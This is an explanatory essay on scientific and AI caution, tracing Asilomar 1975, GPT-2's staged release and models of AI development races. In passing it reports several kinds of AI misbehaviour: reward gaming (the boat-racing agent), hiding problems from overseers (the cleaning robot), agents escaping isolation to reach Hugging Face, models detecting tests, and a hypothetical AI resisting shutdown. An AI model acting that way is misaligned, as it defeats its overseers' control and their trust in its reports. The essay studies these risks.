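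Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter to the conference demanding that the public take part in such decisions. The organisers held no formal discussion of it. They had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who controlled the direction of research, but did not. In his opening remarks, Baltimore also excluded human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique from the discussion. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), says the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends".

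A narrow agenda made agreement possible in four days, but it also suited scientists who wanted to keep outsiders away from their work. Cobb thinks they settled on reform because they feared that the federal government would impose something harsher. That fear clearly affected the vote, but it can't explain how the alarm began, because Pollack made his telephone call in 1971, years before the bills in Congress.

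The role of money is harder to dismiss. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg found out before the conference and, according to Yi, worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most participants didn't know about the application. If they had, they could have accused the signatories of delaying competitors while securing the profits, much as David Sacks later accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Cohen said he would gain nothing personally, and Stanford argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow the safety rules.

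### Why caution carried prestige

The scientists who asked for the pause were famous, so nobody could easily dismiss Berg, Baltimore or Watson as a mediocrity who envied faster colleagues. They could also present themselves as having learned from the physicists. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the moratorium to a 1939 appeal in which a handful of physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data that might help Germany. Berg had studied Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb.

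Junior scientists had less protection. Mertz gave up cloning with recombinant DNA, although her discovery with Davis might have let her clone a gene first. Cohen and Boyer, who used less alarming materials, did so instead and became the legal inventors. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses until the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Most biologists stayed out of the argument. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, calls it "very much a minority affair" and describes how Francis Crick, Watson's old partner, said nothing during an evening's debate on the subject in 1971.

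The agreement was easier to keep because few people were involved. Researchers needed enzymes and plasmids from one another, so they tended to know who was planning what. They also had to publish their methods to get credit for their work, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it to claim a discovery. From 1975, NIH, which funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, could refuse money to anyone who ignored its rules.

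These habits weakened once there was a lot of money to be made. Boyer founded the biotechnology company Genentech with a venture capitalist in April 1976, and several laboratories began racing to clone the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, a researcher at UCSF worked on rat insulin with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that among the young scientists it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". This happened two years after Asilomar, in the same field and partly among the same people, and it is the best evidence in the story that commercial competition can make caution unfashionable.

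Genentech legally avoided some of the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, because NIH was mainly worried about unknown stretches of natural DNA. In October 1980 the company's shares doubled on their first day of trading, and on the same day Berg learned he had won a Nobel Prize. His caution had not ended his career, although in 1977 he had called its political aftermath "nightmarish and disastrous".

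### Lapses and renewals

Biologists have had to learn the lesson several times since. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators found that the researchers had not properly reported side effects in earlier patients, and the head of the institute running the trial had a stake in a company that stood to benefit. The Food and Drug Administration then suspended the institute's trials.

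In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process. Officials used their control over funding, as NIH had in the 1970s, but this time they made the decision themselves, while virologists argued bitterly about whether the work was worth the risk.

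The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored a norm that his colleagues had recently restated. *Trust in Science*, an article from 2017, noted that the debate over editing human embryos had closely followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal talks, then a published call for a ban and then a conference. In November 2018 He announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but only after the twins had been born.

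Researchers acted at an earlier stage on mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and asked colleagues not to make any. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells themselves. Nobody yet knew how to build one, and no company depended on doing so. In February 2025, participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary debated whether to ban the work or control it, and some signed a statement rejecting the idea that mirror life is inevitable. Scientists discussed the subject again at a conference in Paris that June.

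### Which conditions AI shares

In one respect, AI is easier to restrain than recombinant DNA was. By 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 projects that used the technique, and Watson joked that it took only a child's mind to master. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford, and governments could find those companies fairly easily. This advantage shrinks as smaller developers catch up or download published weights, but a pause at the frontier would require persuading fewer people.

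Berg and his colleagues were asking for a halt to their own work, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter on AI, which asked for a six-month halt, did not run the laboratories they addressed. The comparison became closer in 2026, when heads of AI companies called for a slower pace.

But AI has no equivalent of NIH. Frontier developers are funded by investors and revenue, so a government that wanted to stop a project would generally need a law or a contract, whereas NIH needed only to withhold a grant. Even in the 1970s, the guidelines did not bind private companies. Secrecy makes enforcement harder still, because a company can sell access to a model without publishing how it made it.

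The most obvious difference is the size of the commercial stakes. Recombinant DNA had no practical application when the conference met, and participants gave up publications and perhaps a prize. An AI company that stops may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival, which economists have modelled as a race. The insulin affair suggests that biologists would have behaved much worse under the same pressure.

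Developers would also struggle to write a letter as specific as Berg's. He could name the experiments to defer because biologists chose which genes to put in which cell. A general-purpose model may learn to write computer viruses as it learns to write ordinary programs, without its developers putting that ability in, and they find out by testing. They can instead limit computing power or agree to stop when a model passes a certain test, but a limit on computing power would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

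Asilomar's principle of matching precautions to risk transfers better to AI. Anthropic borrowed it in 2023, when it modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A counterpart to the weakened bacterium is harder to find. Biologists could weaken *E. coli* and still do their research, because they didn't need it to survive outside the laboratory. Customers want AI agents that can use the internet and act on their behalf, so an agent without internet access loses much of its commercial value. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tests are less reliable for AI than for bacteria, because some models have shown signs of recognising when they are being tested.

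### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, plainly hoping to benefit from the association. Participants agreed on 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and, in an echo of the 1975 statement, that efforts against AI's risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Thousands of researchers and others signed, including Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. But the principles did not specify any experiments to defer or any body to enforce them, so a company could endorse all 23 and still start training a larger model immediately.

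About 300 people from six continents came to the anniversary meeting in 2025, where AI's role in biotechnology was one of five themes. They published 27 "entreaties" rather than attempting one joint agreement, and each had the support of at least a tenth of those attending (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). The most detailed one set out ways to prevent the misuse of AI in biology. Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner who attended, sums up the mood in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"* as "Move fast, don't ask questions". Cobb, who was also there, heard hours of discussion about how to measure environmental risks, so Kosmehl's summary seems unfair, although he too noticed that few people criticised the industry's pursuit of profit.

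Luis Campos, the historian who helped organise the meeting, thinks the comparison with AI is useful. He values the 1975 conference as an example of experts disagreeing and changing their minds while the science was unsettled. Cobb thinks AI is already past that stage, because once large financial interests are involved it is "already too late to do much to restrict development". That goes too far, since Microsoft changed its ways when it was already one of the richest companies in the world. But it did so because its customers were complaining, and the agreement of a few eminent programmers would probably not have been enough.

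Other critics reject Asilomar as a model even for biology. *Taking responsibility* (2025), an article in *Science*, attributes the meeting's legacy more to its approach to self-regulation than to any rule it produced. Civil society groups attacked that legacy in a statement timed for the anniversary. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) gives their demand in its headline: "Scientists must not be allowed to self-regulate". Their objection applies more strongly to AI companies, which have shareholders to satisfy as well as reputations to protect.

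The fact that the feared epidemics never came may be the most misleading part of the analogy, because opponents of caution can cite it to predict that the harms feared from AI won't come either. Biologists relaxed their rules after several years of experiments with one well-studied strain of bacterium, whose behaviour in 1978 was a good guide to its behaviour in 1980. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a good safety record for the old model is much weaker evidence about the new one.

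## Why did AI researchers long regard warnings about AI as disreputable?

The first people to warn about intelligent machines were as eminent as the biologists who asked for a pause in 1974. Alan Turing, whose theory underlies the general-purpose computer, said in a lecture in about 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Science* that if people can't interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion".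 He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Their reputations didn't suffer, but hardly anyone working on AI took up the problem. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, replied to Wiener in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. This doesn't really address Wiener's concern, which was about what people would put into machines.

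### Promises that failed

AI researchers got into trouble by promising too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

The people paying for AI research repeatedly lost patience with it. In 1966 an American committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government largely stopped funding it. After a scathing report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government withdrew support from AI research at most universities. Investors followed in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists,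 collapsed. Researchers came to call these periods "AI winters", and many began describing their work as machine learning or pattern recognition to avoid being taken for dreamers.

Predictions that AI will overpower humanity and predictions that it will do everyone's work both assume that machines will become extremely capable. To researchers who had lived through an AI winter, both sounded like hype, which had already led to the loss of many grants. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel at Asilomar on the long-term future. Its members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but they wanted more research on keeping the behaviour of complex systems predictable.

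### An argument from outside the universities

By then other people had taken up Good's argument on mailing lists and blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had no degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI. He soon decided that such an AI would probably be catastrophic unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. He set out his ideas in hundreds of blog posts, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, the forum around which the Rationalists gathered.

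Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote about the same danger in academic papers. In 2003 he described an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could make more paperclips with more metal and energy, and none if somebody switched it off, so a sufficiently capable version would have reason to seize resources and stop people from interfering, even if it didn't hate anyone. The same is true of almost any other goal. Designers would therefore have to specify a goal that covered everything people care about, or build a machine that would let them correct it, and nobody knew how to do either.

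AI researchers had a practical reason to ignore these warnings. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on 42 interviews with people in the field, describes how researchers earn a reputation. They change something about a model, compare its scores on standard tasks with those of similar models, and publish the result at a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Universities and company laboratories look at these papers when they decide whom to promote. Yudkowsky's argument was about machines that nobody had built, so it offered no scores to compare and no experiment to repeat.

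Eliezer Yudkowsky's manner also made the warnings seem less respectable. He wrote of "Friendly AI" and of an AI going "foom", and he taught his methods of reasoning partly through a very long Harry Potter fan novel. None of this affects whether his argument is sound, but it was understandable for a busy researcher to read something else first.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known dismissal early in 2015. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. When a reporter asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

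Ng's joke had a technical argument behind it. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives his example of translation software, which had processed nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than any person could read, and still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that the human brain learns very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He had no idea what a safety researcher should do before someone invented those algorithms. He was more worried about machines taking people's jobs.

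In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng repeated the comparison and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He used it again at a conference in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). A year later, he said that people were using hype about evil AI to whitewash the more serious issue of lost jobs, according to Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2017).

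Ng's reasoning doesn't require contempt for anyone, but his joke is much easier to repeat than his reasoning. He also spoke "for those of us shipping AI technology", which implied that people who didn't build AI weren't qualified to worry about it. In the LessWrong thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is unfriendly AI), one user objected that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on, which suggested that worrying about unfriendly AI was absurd too. The user contrasted him with Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook. LeCun also thought human-level AI was a long way off, but he agreed that it would raise important issues that people should be discussing.

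Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later replied that it was more as if people were planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what everyone would breathe. Several companies were already trying to build human-level AI, including DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google.

### How safety became ordinary research

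Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument a respectable publisher and some famous readers, including Musk. But newspapers illustrated the argument with pictures of the Terminator, which many researchers found more irritating than persuasive.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited academics, company researchers and people who had long worried about AI, such as Bostrom, to a meeting in Puerto Rico that was closed to journalists. Participants produced an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", along with a list of topics that ran from employment and law to checking that software does what its designers intended. Thousands of people signed the letter, including LeCun, and Musk gave $10 million for grants. The letter asked for research that many of the signatories would be happy to do, whereas Berg's letter of 1974 had asked scientists to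 stop some of their experiments.

Russell had co-written the textbook from which most students learned AI, so nobody could claim that he didn't understand it. He argued that the field had set itself the wrong goal. Researchers built machines to pursue a fixed objective as well as possible, so a mistake in the objective would do more damage as the machines improved. He wanted machines that were uncertain about what people want and would therefore have a reason to let people correct them. He often compared AI safety to civil engineering, where making sure a bridge stays up is part of the ordinary work and not a separate speciality.

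In June 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They used a cleaning robot to illustrate each problem. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. Its owner can't check everything it throws away, so it has to learn from occasional advice. While trying out ways of mopping, it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical socket. And habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. A graduate student could test a solution to any of these problems in a simulation and publish the result.

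OpenAI described an example that December. One of its programs played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets and repeatedly catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) barely discussed superintelligence, so a researcher could now work on safety and still consider Yudkowsky a crank. This made technical safety work respectable, but not public warnings or withholding a model. When OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, citing possible misuse, some researchers accused it of hype.

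### The text generator that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. On familiar subjects it wrote something reasonable about half the time, but it sometimes described fires burning under water.

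OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model because it feared people would use them to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The staff admitted they weren't sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. They knew other researchers could build the same thing, but they hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish, as people in biotechnology and computer security already did.

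Many researchers laughed at OpenAI's warning that its large language model could be used to spread fake news. LeCun replied on Twitter, in a post he labelled as trolling, that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. OpenAI had given reporters details in advance, and Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted in The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the model while no researchers he knew of had. Dozens of outlets then announced an AI "too dangerous" to release, which OpenAI said was not what it had meant. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created a popular software library for AI, was among those who called the episode a fear-mongering publicity stunt.

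There were serious objections too. Other scientists couldn't fully check OpenAI's results without the model. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent machine-learning researcher, argued that closed models hurt students and academics who couldn't afford to train their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought OpenAI had listed dangers without assessing them rigorously, and recommended giving academics the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

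Much of the disagreement was about what a model is. Shevlane explains that researchers regard published code much as biologists regard a laboratory notebook, as something colleagues need to check a result. But a trained model is also a working machine that anyone who downloads it can use. He says that models therefore have a kind of "diplomatic immunity". Withholding GPT-2 broke a basic rule of science in the view of people who thought of it as a scientific result, but was an ordinary precaution to those who thought of it as a machine.

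In May OpenAI switched to what it called "staged release". It published a model about a quarter of the full size, followed in August by one about half the size, and gave selected partners access to larger versions to study the risks. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy and would release it, but changed his mind after talking to people. In *Addendum* he conceded that his version was weaker than the original and said releasing it would still undermine his message. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues took the opposite view in *OpenGPT-2*, subtitled "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". They built their own version at Brown University and put it online.

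OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November, nine months after announcing it. One partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Another had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91 and the version already public scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

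Critics could conclude that the alarm had been unnecessary and the secrecy useless, since students had copied the model anyway. OpenAI instead took the similar staged releases by Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible". The absence of misuse doesn't settle the argument, since OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know of every threat, and a careful release could also explain why no misuse was seen. But the critics were right that OpenAI had made a frightening suggestion in public with very little evidence about how likely the harm was.

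Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, came to share some of that criticism. In 2024, as Willison reports, he warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. Clark, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela had put their names to the original announcement, and all three later helped found Anthropic. OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, at all. From 2020 it let people use GPT-3 through an online interface, where it could cut off abusers and charge customers, so outsiders found it hard to tell whether it was acting out of caution or commercial interest.

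### What researchers wrote about harm

GPT-2 was unusual because its developers discussed at length how people might abuse it. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, going through each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence. One paper discussed possible negative effects and another mentioned them. The other 98 did not mention any, even though they included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in video. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society that the work might meet, while 96 appealed to performance.

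Two researchers independently coded 40 per cent of the papers, and they agreed well on whether a paper discussed harm. But Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers, so the figures don't describe the whole field. The figures also don't show what the authors privately thought. Researchers have only a few pages and write what they expect reviewers to reward, and someone who was worried about face recognition had no professional reason to mention it.

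In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. Researchers effectively opted out in about 10 per cent of papers, for instance by writing "Not applicable". They did so in a quarter of the papers on theory, as the instructions allowed, but in only 2 per cent of those on applications.

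So most researchers wrote something about consequences when the rules required it, which suggests that the earlier silence owed a lot to convention. It is less clear how much thought they gave it. Ashurst and colleagues found more words associated with benefits than with harms, and point out that authors had an incentive to play down the negative effects of their own work. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked whether authors had discussed negative impacts. The form still includes a question about impacts in 2026, and *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), for example, has a "Yes" beside that question.

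### The rift between AI ethics and AI safety

Companies could not easily dismiss the warnings of AI ethics researchers as science fiction, because these researchers had measurements that the early safety advocates lacked. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The least accurate program misclassified about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

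Many people in AI ethics thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from such findings. Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology, suggested in 2016 that this talk appealed to affluent white men because they had little else to fear from AI. Some safety advocates replied that society can correct a biased system but can't recover from extinction. That argument was bound to sound callous to people whom biased systems were already harming. Effective altruism's funding of safety work deepened the division. In November 2022 Gebru accused the movement of promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety and of helping to fund the race to build the systems it warned about.

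Each group gave the industry arguments against the other. Ng had already cited lost jobs as a reason to dismiss worries about evil AI, and an executive asked about bias could as easily change the subject to the distant future. Nobody has measured how much influence the two groups lost by quarrelling, but they could have made many of the same demands, such as outside testing and better documentation. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in full, it included a "model card", a standard description of a model's uses and limits that Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and other ethics researchers had devised.

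Neither group could rely on a company's goodwill. Gebru's reputation as a researcher was far better established than Yudkowsky's had been, but it did not protect her. She left Google in December 2020 after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

### What the sceptics had right

The sceptics were right that an argument without experiments is hard to improve. The early theorists mostly imagined a machine that pursued a goal its programmers had written down. Much of their work was of little direct use for language models, which learn from human writing and have no such goal in their code. "Concrete Problems" succeeded partly because Amodei and his co-authors accepted this criticism and looked for testable questions. The sceptics were also right that secrecy makes results harder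 to check, and that alarming headlines about harmless products make later warnings less believable.

These researchers mistook the lack of a good research method for evidence that the danger was remote. Ng could not have known whether the new algorithms he thought necessary would take ten years or a thousand. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and its successors, in June 2017, about two years after his remark about Mars. In February 2019, OpenAI reported that GPT-2 could do rudimentary translation without having been trained specifically for that task.

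## Does competition penalise the developer who slows down?

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no paying users to lose, so it suffered little for its caution beyond some mockery. Within a few years language models were products, and a developer that waited could lose customers, investors and staff to a faster rival. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, says that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. If competition is that strong, companies would hurry even if all their staff admired caution, and scorn for caution would explain very little of their haste.

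Competition does penalise developers who slow down, but less consistently than this argument implies. The penalty depends mostly on how far ahead a developer is and how much it minds coming second.

### A race in which safety costs speed

The argument has a mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for its skill and resources. It chooses a safety level, s, anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

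score = c − s

and the team with the highest score finishes first. The AI then works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.5, and everyone then faces a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

Teams also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between them. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

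Suppose two teams, A with capability 0.8 and B with 0.6, know each other's capabilities. The team with the higher score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins the race, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity is 1, so each team gets nothing if the other succeeds. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, and it prefers an almost 30 per cent chance of success to losing. A therefore has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. It stops at a safety level of 0.2, which gives it a score of 0.6, because B could match that only by dropping every precaution and making disaster certain. A then wins the race with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

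Now halve the enmity to 0.5. A can keep its safety level at 0.4, because B would have to go down to 0.2 to catch up. Winning that way is worth 0.2 to B. Letting A win is worth the same, a 40 per cent chance of a success that B values at 0.5. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

s = (c of leader − c of follower) / e

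The model penalises a leader only for being more careful than its lead allows. A developer with a large enough lead can take every precaution and still win.

The calculation changes if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e to the team. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ / (e × n). For two teams, with μ and e both equal to 1, that safety level is 0.5.

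This table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, using the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues. A high μ means that skill usually decides the race and that cutting corners gains little.

| μ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team an added reason to take risks.

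Throughout the model, lowering enmity or raising μ reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. In some rows disaster is more likely when teams know everyone's capability, and in others when they know only their own. Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. At enmity 0.5 and μ of 6, for example, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against four others.

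The central result needs two stronger assumptions, that every precaution slows a team down and that only one team can win. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, disputes the first, stating that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". That is plausible for a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon, but less so for an extra month of testing. The second assumption fits badly with the AI market so far, in which several companies sell rival models and a company that is behind in September may be ahead by November. A company that comes second in such a market loses some revenue. It would behave like a team with enmity 1 only if it believed that the first powerful AI would decide everything, or if it deeply distrusted its rivals.

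### An experiment with pairs of players

Researchers can study how people behave in a small experimental race, though they can't randomly assign companies to real ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, 44 per cent of whom were South African. They told each pair of participants to imagine running two companies in a race for "technological supremacy".

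In every round, both players chose between a Safe move, which took them forward one step, and an Unsafe move, which took them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe moves also earned more points in each round. If both players chose Safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6.

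The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Even in the most dangerous version of the race, players had a strong incentive to play Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and collects 59 points. A player who makes a single Unsafe move wins by half a step and collects 110.4 points, with a 10 per cent risk of losing them, for an average of about 99. But if both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect fewer than 7 points.

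Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it didn't. They later added the group whose maximum risk was 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. But 69 per cent of that group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the group whose maximum risk was 60 per cent, and the difference in behaviour was not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

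The more interesting findings come from exploratory analysis, which researchers choose after seeing the data, so it turns up more false patterns. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 and 1.8 times as high in the two fullest models. An increase of that size would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

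The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being behind predicted more Unsafe play in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other), and only when both players had just played Safe. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were behind tended, if anything, to play Unsafe less. The effect of a rival's move is also somewhat uncertain. In a model that Fernández Domingos and Han specified in advance, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive throughout, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of Unsafe play by only about 1.3, and the effect narrowly missed significance.

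Players with no particular love of risk, and no ideology about technology, seem to take more risks when they see a rival doing it, which at least makes it more believable that companies do the same. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition added. The players risked a couple of pounds of their own winnings, whereas an AI company can impose much of the harm on other people, which should make the company bolder. But a company also has lawyers and a reputation to consider, and its managers can call their counterparts at a rival firm. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, although the paper prominently reports the predictions that failed.

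### Google's caution and ChatGPT's release

Google is the obvious example of a company that waited. It announced the chatbot LaMDA in May 2021 but didn't release it to the public, saying it still had work to do on safety and accuracy. Two engineers behind the project, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had wanted to release a chatbot sooner and left that year to found Character.AI. In the summer of 2022 the company dismissed another engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Google then let small groups try a restricted version.

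OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. The *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting in December that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation. Two months later Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which used its LaMDA language model. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

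Google researchers invented the transformer, and the company had a working chatbot well before ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI got the users and the fame. Anyone at another company who was thinking of delaying a launch could easily conclude that Google had lost out by being careful, and that they would too.

But Google had other reasons to wait. Its search engine earned about $162 billion in 2022, mostly from advertisements beside lists of links. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements, and each answer costs more to produce, so Google might have hesitated to release even a safe chatbot. It was also badly organised for the job, because two large research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, worked separately until Google merged them in April 2023. Managers who are worried about revenue or can't agree on a product may well describe the delay as responsible, and outsiders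 can't easily tell how much of it was due to caution.

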